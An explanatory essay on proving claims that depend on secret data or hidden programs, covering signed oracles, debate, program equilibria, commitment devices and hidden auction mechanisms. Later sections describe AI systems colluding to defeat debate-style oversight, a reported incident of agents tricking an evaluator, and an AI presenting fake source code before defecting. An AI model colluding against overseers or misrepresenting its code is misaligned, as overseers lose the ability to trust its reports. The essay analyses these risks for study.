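Now suppose E does pass Test 1, the rest of the table is the same, and the company is honest. The partner receives the same messages as before, but it should accept the honest company (completeness) and reject the cheating one (soundness). Only the laboratory's answer about E on Test 1 differs between the two cases, so the partner has to ask about E to tell them apart, which requires knowing that the molecule is E.

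The partner can't save this question for companies it suspects of cheating, because it can't tell which those are until it asks. So it also has to ask in an honest run, and by then it has learned the company's secret.

This reasoning works only if the faked tables look like genuine ones, and they do. There are seven ways for E to fail at least one of three tests, so a table in which only E passes could be made from any of seven tables with no passing molecule. The same is true of the other molecules. A cheat that starts from a random table with no passing molecule and changes a random row to pass all three tests is therefore equally likely to produce any table with exactly one passing molecule.

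With only eight molecules, the partner could run all 24 tests itself, so there would be no secret to protect. The theorem uses 2ᵐ candidates and m tests. If m is 128, a company that knows the right candidate can check it with 128 tests, but a partner that doesn't would have to search through 2¹²⁸ candidates, which is infeasible. The probability that no candidate passes is then about 0.37.

Chiesa and colleagues also calculate how badly privacy must fail. Over all random tables, three probabilities must add up to at least the probability that no candidate passes:

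- the probability that the verifier rejects an honest prover
- the probability that it accepts a cheat
- the probability that someone with the verifier's records can recover a valid secret.

If the first two are 1% each, the third is at least 35%. This argument couldn't give a much higher value, because it counts only tables with exactly one passing candidate, which make up about 37% of large tables. An attacker could also recover the secret easily. If the verifier asked the oracle 1,000 questions, the attacker could replay them and run all 128 tests on every candidate that appears in them, which would take at most about 129,000 questions.

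### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every oracle. It doesn't show that any particular claim about a drug is unprovable. Real test results aren't independent coin flips, and similar molecules often behave in similar ways. For example, the company might run a public toxicity model on its molecule and supply an inference proof of the result. This would prove what the model predicts, but the laboratory might still find something different.

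The difficulty also disappears if the oracle is a program whose code is available, because the prover can write the program as a circuit. This works for real hash functions, even though cryptographers often treat them as random oracles in security arguments. Nor is there a difficulty when the question to the oracle contains nothing secret. If the valve buyer wanted to prove that its hidden limit exceeded a price on a public website, the supplier could look up the price and ask for an ordinary predicate proof.

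Another kind of structure reduces the work of checking but doesn't by itself protect secrets. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies robust computations, whose result stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose the oracle is a lawyer who judges the 1,000 clauses of a contract, and a false verdict on the whole contract would require at least 10% of the reported judgements to be wrong. If the verdict were false, a verifier that asked the lawyer again about 50 randomly chosen clauses would have at most about a 0.5% chance of missing every wrong judgement.

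Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption for human judgement, because people make mistakes and an important result shouldn't depend on a few of their answers. Taking the majority view of several people can make a result more robust. The assumption doesn't suit a drug that must pass every test, because a single failure changes the result. It also doesn't keep the drug's molecule secret, because asking even once whether the molecule binds to its target reveals its entire structure to the verifier.

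They also give a protocol that needs only one question when the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be rewritten as such a polynomial, but someone with access to the whole database would have to answer questions about the rewritten version.

### Adding an opponent

Another approach is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 for supervising AI systems. Two AI models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a weaker verifier, such as a person. If one model relies on a false answer from the oracle, the other can point it out, and the verifier needs to check only that answer. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is, so a person might need to read only a few sentences of a long contract.

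Debate requires one of the two models to be truthful and the two to be equally capable. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions will always hold.

Debate also fails to protect the secret in general. If both models know the molecule, a dishonest one can reveal it to the partner. If only the company's model knows it, the opposing model has no secret information and, when honest, follows a known program. Chiesa and colleagues point out that the partner could therefore run that program itself. The debate then becomes an exchange between one prover and one verifier, so the impossibility theorem applies. In the small table, either the partner or the opposing model would have to ask about E to expose the fake.

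This argument assumes that an honest opponent can run in polynomial time. The theorem doesn't cover debates where the honest opponent needs longer, but those would be of little practical use.

### Letting the laboratory sign its answers

The problem comes from the partner having to ask the laboratory whether a result is genuine. Chiesa and colleagues remove that need by having the oracle sign each answer together with the question. An oracle that does this is called a signed oracle. The drug company could then proceed as follows:

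1. It sends its molecule to the laboratory, which runs the three tests. For each one, the laboratory signs a record of the molecule, the test and the result.
2. The company keeps the records and signatures to itself.
3. It gives the partner a zero-knowledge proof that it knows a molecule and three signed records, that all three records concern this molecule and report a pass, and that the signatures are valid under the laboratory's public key.

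Everything in the third step is ordinary computation, so a circuit can express it. The company can no longer cheat with molecule E, because the laboratory signed "fail" for Test 1 and the company can't forge the laboratory's signature on "pass".

Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every oracle and every oracle-aided computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist. These are functions for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Verification is also fast, because the partner needs only the laboratory's public key and a short proof. Signatures therefore avoid both the cost problem shown by the 2025 result and the privacy problem shown by the new one.

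Their protocol is meant to show that such proofs are possible. A cheat could have up to about a 3/4 chance of passing one session, so the two sides repeat it. The chance of passing all 128 sessions is about 1 in 10¹⁶, but they take 257 rounds of messages. They expect modern hash-based proof systems to make the method efficient in practice, but they don't report any measurements.

Goldwasser and Kalai (2026), in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, independently used signed oracles to make short proofs that anyone can check without querying the oracle. The prover can update the proof after each step of a computation, which suits an agent whose task continues over many messages. Their results are about proof length, and they don't claim that the proofs hide the data.

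Goldwasser and Kalai also show why signatures matter if an auditor is to check the proof later. Without signatures, a verifier of a robust computation can ask the oracle about a small sample of the answers, but a cheating prover that could predict the sample would make sure those answers were correct. The verifier therefore has a secret key that conceals which answers it will check, and an auditor without the key can't check the proof. They prove that, in general, a verifier can't avoid this problem if it uses no secret or random choices, has only short public parameters and asks few questions.

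### Who signs, and what they learn

In the employee example, the doctor would sign each judgement. This adds little risk to the employee's privacy, because the doctor reviews the records anyway. In the drug example, the laboratory would sign the test results. The zero-knowledge proof hides the molecule from the partner, but the laboratory sees it, so the company has to trust the laboratory to keep it secret. This may be acceptable too, since drug companies already send compounds to outside laboratories under confidentiality agreements.

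The partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and to protect its signing key. If the company chooses and pays the laboratory, the partner may reasonably want to approve the choice.

A database provider can sign its own answers. Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including a version number in each question, so that an answer from last year's database can't be presented as current. Trusted hardware could run a database or a model and sign the answers, and a zkTLS notary can attest that a reply came from a particular ordinary website.

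Signatures don't close the source-integrity gap, because a signed answer may still be wrong. In a physical test, the company could also send the laboratory a safer compound and claim it is molecule E, so the laboratory would have to check the compound's structure for itself.

Real tests can also give different results when repeated, unlike the oracle in the theorem, which always gives the same answer to the same question. A company could therefore repeat a test until it got a signed pass, much as a developer could keep resubmitting a faulty model to an auditor. The laboratory could prevent this by signing only one result per molecule, or by recording how many times it ran the test.

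If one laboratory runs every test, its signed statement that the committed molecule passed may be enough. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the results come from several laboratories, or when the partner decides later what it wants to know. For example, the partner might ask whether the average of 12 signed measurements is above a certain level. The company could prove this without revealing the individual measurements or asking the laboratories for anything new.

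## Can agents that hide their programs still cooperate?

The reorder promise binds only the buyer. In many dealings, each side would behave well only if it knew that the other would too. Suppose the supplier can ship good valves or cheap ones that fail early, and the buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint and withhold part of the price. They deal once, and each decides before it knows what the other has done. Their payoffs are:

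| | Supplier is honest | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer is honest** | 3 each | buyer 0, supplier 5 |
| **Buyer cheats** | buyer 5, supplier 0 | 1 each |

Each side gets more by cheating, whether the other is honest (5 instead of 3) or cheats (1 instead of 0). Both therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were honest. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which game theorists call honesty "cooperation" and cheating "defection". Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

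### Programs that read each other's code

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. One such program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits any other program instead makes the opponent's program defect, and so gets at most 1. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

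*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself is fragile. If one player adds a harmless comment to its code, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

Later programs examine what the opponent does instead of how its code is written. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) discusses one called DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches for a proof, up to a certain length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. No opponent can exploit it, because the proof system proves only true statements.

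The outcome is less obvious when DupocBot meets its own copy, since each seems to be waiting for the other. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives a short version of the argument for a similar program. Let P be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy".

1. If P has a short enough proof, the program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this "if" statement by reading the code.
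2. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", it can also prove P.
3. P therefore has a proof. If the program searches far enough, it finds the proof and cooperates.

Working out such results is laborious even for tiny programs. Duclaux and colleagues needed about 159,000 lines in the proof assistant Lean, most of them written by language models, to check their results for a small collection of programs. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes an automated system that re-proved 40 of 45 results about nine programs. These methods are far from being able to handle an agent built on a large language model.

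### Why an agent might hide its code

An agent that can read its opponent's code can also learn how to exploit it. Suppose the buyer's agent ignores a threat if the possible loss is below €1 million and pays if the loss is higher. This rule may be sensible, because large threats are harder to make and therefore rarer. But anyone who knows the threshold can threaten a loss of €1.1 million and get paid.

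The agent wants others to believe that it never gives in, while still being able to pay in an emergency. It therefore has to hide the threshold at which it would pay, and any record of past payments that would reveal that threshold. A cheat could use the same secrecy to hide a plan to defect, so the agent needs a way to show that it will cooperate without revealing the rest of its program.

### Checking code under encryption

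One protocol that people have discussed informally uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Agent A wants to convince agent B that its code is trustworthy:

1. A encrypts its code with its own key and sends it to B.
2. B runs a checking program on the encrypted code. The checker outputs 1 if the code is trustworthy and 0 if it isn't, and signs the result with B's signing key. All of this happens under the encryption, so B can't read the result yet.
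3. B sends the encrypted result to A, which decrypts it and makes sure that it contains only a 0 or a 1 and a signature.
4. A sends the decrypted result back. B recognises its own signature, which A can't forge, and so knows that the result came from its checker.

People discussing the protocol noticed that A can check the form of the answer but not the question. B could replace the trustworthiness check with "Would this agent pay if threatened with a loss of €500,000?" and A would return the answer. Each answer reveals only one bit, but B could halve the range each round and, after ten rounds, locate the threshold at which the agent would pay to within €1,000, if it lies between €0 and €1,024,000.

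Even the limit of one bit per round depends on the signature scheme. Many schemes include a random number in each signature, and B's checker could choose that number to encode part of A's code, so the agents need a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each result. A can also refuse to return a 0, so B has to treat a missing reply as a failure.

The protocol's author admits a more basic gap, which is that nothing shows that the code A sent is the code A runs. In *Proof of Collusion*, an informal essay on cooperation between AI systems, Nisan Stiennon describes how to exploit this: an AI writes a copy of DupocBot, presents it as its own source code, and defects once the other side has cooperated. Stiennon suggests closing the gap with trusted hardware and audits of the factories that make the chips. (Registering a program's hash, as BAID does, helps only if no other program can act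 for the same principal.)

### Proving one clause

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the encrypted check. Both agents would know the exact statement in advance, so neither could secretly ask about something else. The following construction is a sketch that combines standard tools, not a published protocol with a security proof. Each agent makes a cryptographic commitment to its program and proves that the program contains this clause:

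"If the other agent proves that its committed program contains this clause, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

The clause refers to itself, because its code must specify what the other agent's proof has to show, and that includes the clause. The agents can avoid a circular definition by fixing a general proof checker before they write the clause. The checker takes any text and any commitment, and tests a proof that the committed program contains that text. The clause then tells the program to read the clause's text from its own memory and pass it to the checker.

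This construction doesn't need Löb's theorem either. Each agent proves only that its own program contains a certain piece of text, which it can do before hearing anything from the other agent. DupocBot instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, which depends on what the opponent can prove about DupocBot.

The proof must also show that nothing else in the program can change the move. The program therefore needs a fixed structure in which the clause alone decides whether to cooperate, while the hidden part handles everything else, including threats. If the clause can run as a separate program, like the wrapper for the buyer's second order, the agents can publish it. A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the clause is part of a larger secret program that might override it.

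The two agents would then proceed as follows:

1. They agree on the clause, the proof checker, a session number and a deadline.
2. Each sends a commitment to its program.
3. Each sends its proof. The proof covers both commitments, the session number and the sender's identity, so that an agent can't copy its opponent's commitment and proof and present them as its own.
4. After the deadline, each program checks the proof it has received and makes its move.

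If both agents follow the protocol, both proofs are valid and each agent gets a payoff of 3. An agent that sends no proof makes the other defect, so it gets at most 1. It gains nothing from seeing the other's proof first, because that proof doesn't commit the other to cooperating with an agent that sends none.

An agent could also try to forge a proof and then defect. If the forgery succeeds with probability p, the agent's average payoff is 5p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 4p. This is more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation only if p is above one half, and p is negligible with a sound proof system. The same calculation applies to an agent that secretly runs a different program, where p is the chance that nobody notices in time. In that case, p could well be above one half if nothing ties the committed program to the agent's actions.

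The buyer can cheat more subtly by running the right program but never giving it the supplier's proof. The program then defects, as its clause requires, while the supplier's program has a valid proof from the buyer and cooperates. The buyer gets 5 without forging anything. A lost message would have the same effect by accident. The two agents can't rule this out between themselves, because one of them always sends the last message and can't know whether it arrived.

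The agents could post their proofs on a public record that both programs must read, or give them to a third party that passes on both or neither. But if a third party can carry out both moves, each agent can tell it, "Cooperate if the other side does", and nobody has to prove anything about a program. The construction is therefore most useful when the programs have to act on their own later, on hardware that controls what they run and what they read.

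*zk-Agreements* (2025) describes a related building block. A buyer and a seller commit to a confidential contract with a hash, and a zero-knowledge proof later shows that someone evaluated compliance with it correctly. This hides the contract from outsiders, but the two parties don't hide their programs from each other.

### How much the other side has to know

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues helps explain why proving a single clause might be enough. They study programs that receive only partial information about their opponents. Suppose each player can always switch to a program that behaves differently but looks the same to its opponent. Then the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are the Nash equilibria of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection.

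Two agents could therefore reveal a great deal about themselves, such as their developer and most of their code, and still be unable to cooperate if the revealed part doesn't determine the move. A proof of the clause reveals much less, but it makes a change in the relevant behaviour visible. (The theorem treats what each program learns as given, so the proofs still have to be reliable.)

Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight small programs. Each program received a signal about its opponent's identity, and transparency was measured as the share of uncertainty about that identity that the signal removed. A program cooperated if the signal made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with. With a threshold of 80%, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 full cooperation became possible and every simulated population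 reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

The exact thresholds depend on those eight programs and on the design of the signals. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. It remains one with the clause too, because the buyer gains nothing by sending a proof if the supplier never sends one. The two also have to agree on the clause beforehand and use exactly the same text, so some of the fragility of Tennenholtz's program remains.

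### Disclosing information on condition

Agents may also fail to cooperate because each has private information about its situation. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts an example about two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory but doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. If country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and country 2 fights if its army is actually strong.

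Country 2 could let inspectors see its army, but they would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Suppose country 1 gains two points from a surprise attack on the weak point and loses three from one on the other place. If it had to guess, it would lose half a point on average, so it won't launch a surprise attack without an inspection, but it will after one. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the two countries go to war over the territory.

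DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player submit a commitment device, a binding rule that can depend on the other players' rules. The device determines which action the player takes and whether to reveal the player's private information to each of the others. If everyone uses the agreed device, the devices reveal the information and play the agreed actions. If a player uses a different one, the others' devices reveal nothing to that player and punish it. Country 2 can therefore commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1's device rules out the surprise attack.

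They prove that these devices can support any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could get while the others punished it. This includes efficient outcomes, where no player could do better without making another worse off. Forges's earlier theorem, for devices that can't reveal information, covers only outcomes in which no player would gain by lying about its private information.

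The result assumes that disclosures can't be false, every device can respond to the others, and no player can escape its own device. It also assumes that the players share a random signal and start with the same beliefs about how likely each kind of private information is. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor AI systems currently have these abilities, and they present the result as an ideal standard.

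In the war example, country 2 could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its army is strong without revealing the weak point, if trustworthy records of the army existed. It then wouldn't need to bind country 1. Conditional disclosure is still necessary when the other side needs to know the dangerous fact itself.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe computer programs that approximate these devices. Each program simulates the others to see whether they would disclose and cooperate. The programs occasionally disclose and cooperate without checking, which stops the simulations from continuing forever but makes the programs slightly exploitable. If the chance of skipping the check is 1% and the highest payoff in the game is 5, a player can gain at most about 0.1 by deviating.

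These programs still have to read each other's code, which could reveal the private information inside it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code and the private information in separate modules, or placing copies of the agents in a secure box where they inspect each other and report only the agreed results. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) proposes a similar use of trusted hardware, in which an agent examines a secret and then verifiably forgets it if there is no deal.

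### When refusing to prove something reveals it

An agent can also reveal something by declining to give a proof. Suppose suppliers compete for repeat customers by offering each buyer a rebate equal to the profit they expect from its later orders. There are three equally common types of buyer:

- Reliable buyers bring in €9,000.
- Average buyers bring in €5,000.
- Unreliable buyers bring in €4,000.

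If nobody can prove their type, every buyer gets the average rebate, €6,000. Now suppose buyers can prove their type for free. Reliable buyers do so, because it raises their rebate to €9,000. Suppliers realise that the silent buyers are average or unreliable, so they cut the rebate for silent buyers to €4,500. Average buyers then prove their type too, because it gets them €5,000. Only unreliable buyers stay silent, so suppliers can identify them without a proof and give them €4,000.

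Economists call this unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each described it in 1981. DiGiovanni and Clifton list several conditions under which it fails, and the same numbers illustrate two of them:

- **Proofs cost money.** If a proof costs €2,000, a reliable buyer still gains from giving one, because it keeps €7,000. An average buyer would keep only €3,000, which is less than even an unreliable buyer gets. Both lower types stay silent, and suppliers offer them €4,500.
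- **Some buyers can't make proofs.** If half of each type use software that can't produce them, silence might have an innocent explanation. Suppliers then offer silent buyers €5,400, so average buyers prefer to stay silent even if they could prove their type. Reliable buyers without the software lose €3,600 through no fault of their own.

Unravelling can also fail because a proof would reveal something harmful, as the inspection does in the war example. Zero-knowledge proofs weaken this excuse for withholding a proof, because they can establish the requested fact without revealing the rest. Other excuses also weaken as these proofs become easier to produce and more common. With fewer excuses to refuse, an agent might have less privacy in practice, even though each proof reveals only the requested fact.

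The threat threshold could unravel in this way. An agent that never gives in would benefit from proving it, so others would suspect that any agent without such a proof has a threshold. An agent with a high threshold could then prove that it ignores all threats below €1 million, and agents with successively lower thresholds could do the same. A policy of refusing all questions about threats would protect agents with low thresholds only if tougher agents also followed it. Schlegel and Sun point out that the standard results assume that nobody can take back a disclosure, so verifiable forgetting might change which facts agents choose to reveal.

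### Binding the moves instead of the programs

Agents can sometimes cooperate without proving anything about their programs if someone else can see or control what they do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players could sign a contract not to defect, and a court could tell whether either player broke it by looking at what they did.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study how far promises of this kind can go. They look for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a game that leave no player worse off, and can make players better off, whichever way the original game would have gone. In their main example, two countries dispute a sea passage. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. They agree to choose on paper first and then carry out a result that depends on both choices:

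| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

The new payoffs are averages. For instance, the countries get 5 and 2 by drawing lots between two ways of dividing the whole passage, worth 8 and −1 or −1 and 8. They get −4 each by tossing a fair coin between war and joint control. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld's table gives −5.5 for this case, but that doesn't fit their own formula, in which each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2.)

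Because every payoff changes by the same formula, the new game has the same structure as the old one. A country that would have sent its navy therefore has the same reason to choose "navy" on paper. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players play games with the same structure in the same way, and that they ignore any option that is always worse than another. Under these assumptions, each result is at least as good for both countries as the one it replaces.

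The countries can use cryptographic commitments to make their choices simultaneously and to toss coins fairly. Afterwards, anyone can see whether they carried out the agreed result. Finding such an agreement is fairly easy when it can use lotteries, but can be computationally hard when players may only promise to avoid certain actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider agreements that depend on what each player would have done by default. These agreements require credible evidence of how each player makes decisions, so players again face the problem of proving something about a hidden program.

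In 2026, Ondras presented *Lean-Verified Handshake*, a system in which agents state whether they will cooperate and a wrapper makes these statements binding. It applies to Stag Hunts, games in which cooperation is the best reply to cooperation. For example, two cooperators might get 4 each and two defectors 2 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Players may still defect because defecting is safer. Ondras proves in Lean that, with the wrapper, declaring cooperation never does worse than declaring defection and sometimes does better.

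The theorem doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where an agent has more reason to lie because defecting against a cooperator has the highest payoff. It also assumes a truthful oracle. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean*, which formalizes the same result, identifies its one trust assumption, that an outside attestation faithfully reflects what the agent intends. For hidden agents, most of the problem is establishing that the attestation is faithful. Ondras only sketches how trusted hardware and digital credentials might do this.

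Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, avoid the question of intent by checking each action. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and must supply a proof with every tool call, showing that the call keeps to an agreed contract. In their example, a travel agency's agent can spend at most €2,000 and can send a family's passport only to the consulate. If the agent tries to book a badly rated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the call breaks the contract, so the agent can't supply a valid proof and the booking doesn't go through.

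The family doesn't have to inspect the agent or know which program it runs, but it must trust the Airlock's software, the hardware that attests to it, and the description of what each tool does. The proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and so far the design covers only one agent under one contract. Still, for a task that runs entirely through the Airlock, this approach is much more practical than proving how a language model will behave.

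### Threats and collusion

An agent that can prove it will keep a promise can also prove it will carry out a threat. Suppose an extortionist demands €10,000 and threatens to cause €100,000 of damage. Carrying out the threat would cost the extortionist €20,000, so the victim might suspect a bluff. But if the extortionist can prove that its program will cause the damage unless the victim pays, and that nobody can stop the program, the victim is better off paying.

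The victim could protect itself by proving first that its program never pays, because the extortionist would then gain nothing by committing to the threat. But if each side commits before it learns what the other has done, the victim refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat. A public rule against paying also works only if the agent gives up the option of paying even in an emergency.

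Subtler pressure is possible even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The buyer could commit to cheating 60% of the time if the supplier is always honest, and every time otherwise. If the supplier accepted, it would get 1.2 on average and the buyer would get 4.2. If it refused, it would get at most 1. DiGiovanni and Clifton's theorem allows both lopsided results like this and fair ones, and doesn't predict which the players will choose. Agreements like the one about the sea passage can make a failed negotiation less destructive, but they don't remove the stronger side's advantage.

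Cooperation between agents can also harm other people. Two sellers' agents might each prove that it will keep prices high if the other does. Debate and some other methods of supervising AI systems rely on one system to report the faults of another. Duclaux and colleagues model collusion between such systems as mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so their finding that transparency helps cooperation suggests that it could also help these systems collude. *Proof of Collusion* raises the same concern about debate and suggests that zero-knowledge proofs would let AI systems check each other's promises without exposing their decision processes.

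This danger isn't close for agents built on large language models, because they would have to prove how large neural networks behave. One reply to *Proof of Collusion* argues that if people could verify networks that well, making AI systems safe would also be much easier. But agents could collude sooner with simpler tools, such as small wrappers on trusted hardware, without proving anything about their models.

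Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers control what agents can learn about one another. If agents that are supposed to check each other can't tell whether the other has changed its behaviour, they can't make the credible promises that support collusion. However, Duclaux and colleagues also cite reports of the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked together to trick an evaluator and some ended their own runs to obtain information for others. Their account doesn't involve proofs about programs, so preventing agents from exchanging such proofs may not be enough to stop collusion.

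## Can a seller or auctioneer be bound to rules it never shows?

Goethe once tried to find out how much his publisher would pay for one of his poems. He set a secret minimum price, entrusted it to his lawyer, and asked the publisher for a bid. If the bid was below the minimum, there would be no deal. Otherwise, the publisher would pay Goethe's price however high the bid was, so the publisher had no reason to understate what the poem was worth to him. The plan failed because the lawyer leaked the price. The publisher could then bid that amount, and Goethe couldn't learn how much more the publisher would have paid.

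Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2026) retell this story in *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* and ask whether cryptography could replace the lawyer. The lawyer was supposed to hide the price from the publisher and to stop Goethe from changing it after seeing the bid. Publishing the price would have bound Goethe but given away his secret. In economics, a mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids or other reports into an outcome. Canetti and colleagues show how a seller can commit to a mechanism, in both the cryptographic and the strategic sense, without revealing it to anyone.

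A price can reveal the seller's costs, which is one reason to hide it. Suppose a supplier's agent sells a spare part, and everyone knows that buyers' values are spread evenly between €0 and €100. The most profitable price is then halfway between €100 and the supplier's cost. A buyer who sees a price of €60 can work out that the part costs the supplier €20.

### A hidden price of €60

Now suppose the price of €60 is hidden, and the buyer's agent reports the most it would pay. If the agent reports €70, it gets the part for €60, and the seller opens its cryptographic commitment to show that it had fixed this price in advance. If the agent reports €50, there is no sale, and the agent learns only that the price is higher than €50.

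The buyer can safely report the truth because this mechanism has two properties:

- Individual rationality means that a truthful buyer doesn't lose on average by taking part. Here it never pays more than the part is worth to it.
- Incentive compatibility means that no false report gets the buyer a better result than the truth. If the part is worth €70 to the buyer, reporting €65 changes nothing, and reporting €55 loses a bargain worth €10. If the part is worth €50, reporting €70 means overpaying by €10.

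If the seller could set the price after the buyer reported its value, it would charge €69 to a buyer who reported €70, so the buyer would do better to understate its value. But neither property guarantees a good price, since a hidden price of €1,000 has both.

### The three messages

In the protocol, the two sides exchange three messages:

1. The seller sends a cryptographic commitment to the mechanism, with a zero-knowledge proof that the mechanism is individually rational and incentive compatible.
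2. The buyer checks the proof, decides whether to take part and, if so, reports its value.
3. The seller announces the outcome and proves that the committed mechanism produces it for that report.

The buyer has the same choices as in a sale with public rules, so the cryptography adds no new opportunities for threats or bluffs. The protocol needs public random numbers from a source that neither side controls, such as the randomness beacon run by the US standards agency NIST.

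Canetti and colleagues work through several examples in which the seller commits separately to each binary digit of the price. A price of €60, counted in tens of euros, is 6, or 110 in binary. In the small group from Schnorr's protocol, the seller could commit to a 0 by raising 2 to a secret power and to a 1 by raising 3 to a secret power. With the powers 2, 4 and 3, its commitments are 3² = 9, 3⁴ = 12 and 2³ = 8 (as remainders after division by 23). The buyer can't tell whether the first digit is 0 or 1, because 2⁵ also leaves a remainder of 9.

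If the buyer reports €40, the seller has to show that the price is at least €50, which is 101 in binary when counting in tens of euros. The price is that high if its first digit is 1 and at least one of the other two is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows which power of 3 gives 9, and which power of 3 gives either 12 or 8. An either-or proof, like the one for binary digits in the Proof Gateway, hides which of the two the seller knows.

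The same method works for a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price, whichever is higher. With a hidden reserve of €60, bidders learn different amounts depending on the bids:

| Two highest bids | Result | What the seller reveals about the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| €50 and €40 | no sale | it is above €50 |
| €70 and €50 | the winner pays €60 | it is €60 |
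| €90 and €75 | the winner pays €75 | it is at most €75 |

A seller can also keep part of the mechanism secret after a sale. Suppose the buyer needs one part and values a standard one at €70 and a premium one at €90. The hidden prices are €60 and €85, so the mechanism sells the buyer the standard part, for a gain of €10 instead of €5. The seller reveals the €60 price and proves only that the premium part costs at least €80, which shows that the buyer would not have gained more by buying the premium part.

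### Proving incentive compatibility

Any fixed price is incentive compatible, so the seller doesn't need to prove anything about it in the first message. Canetti and colleagues therefore give an example with two hidden prices, one for a 50% chance of getting the item and another for the remaining 50%. The buyer gets each 50% chance if half of its reported value covers the price of that chance, but it can't get the second without the first.

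Suppose a 50% chance of getting the item costs €20, and raising that chance to 100% costs another €40. A buyer that truthfully reports a value of €70 pays €20 for the 50% chance and gains €15 on average. If it exaggerated its value to get the item for certain, it would pay €60 and gain €10. If the two prices were reversed, the truthful buyer would get nothing, because the 50% chance would cost €40 and be worth only €35 to it. By claiming a value of €80, it would get the item for certain at €60 and gain €10.

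The mechanism is incentive compatible exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove this by comparing the hidden digits, without revealing either price. If the buyer later gets the item for certain, the seller commits to the digits carried in adding the two prices and proves each step of the addition, which shows that the prices add up to €60. The buyer never learns how the €60 was divided between the two prices.

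### Hiding the price after a sale

The seller can hide the price even from a buyer who pays it, by making the payment random. With a hidden price of €60, a buyer whose report is high enough always gets the item, and pays €80 with probability 3/4 and nothing otherwise. The average payment is €60, but the buyer sees only whether it owes €80 or nothing.

The two sides must make this draw together, since either might cheat. The seller commits to a random number from 0 to 7, say 5 (101 in binary), and the buyer then sends its own, say 1 (001). The protocol flips each of the seller's digits where the buyer's digit is 1, which gives 100, or 4. The buyer pays if the result is below 6, which is true of six of the eight possible numbers. The seller proves that the result is below 6 without revealing either number. The draw is fair if at least one side chose its number at random.

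This mechanism is individually rational only on average. A buyer with a value of €70 loses €10 three times out of four and gains €70 the rest of the time, for an average gain of €10. An agent with a strict spending limit of €70 couldn't take part.

### What the general theorem guarantees

Canetti and colleagues extend the method to any mechanism that a program can carry out, with any number of participants. They set four requirements, given a limit on an attacker's computing power and a small allowed probability of failure, ε:

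- Implementing: if the seller follows the protocol with a suitable mechanism, every check passes and the outcome is the one that the mechanism gives.
- Committing: whatever the seller does, if the checks pass, the outcome comes from an individually rational and incentive-compatible mechanism fixed before the buyers reported. This may fail with probability at most ε.
- Hiding: if two mechanisms both have the proved properties and give the same outcome for the actual reports, nobody can tell which one the seller used. An attacker's chance of answering "the first one" may differ by at most ε between the two cases.
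- Computationally unobtrusive: honest participants do little more work than they would with public rules. Their work may grow with the attacker's computing power, but more slowly than even its millionth root.

They prove that a protocol can meet all four requirements if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. Any one of four sets of assumptions is enough, including the security of RSA encryption and the difficulty of "learning with errors", the problem of solving equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers expect learning with errors, unlike RSA, to remain hard for quantum computers.

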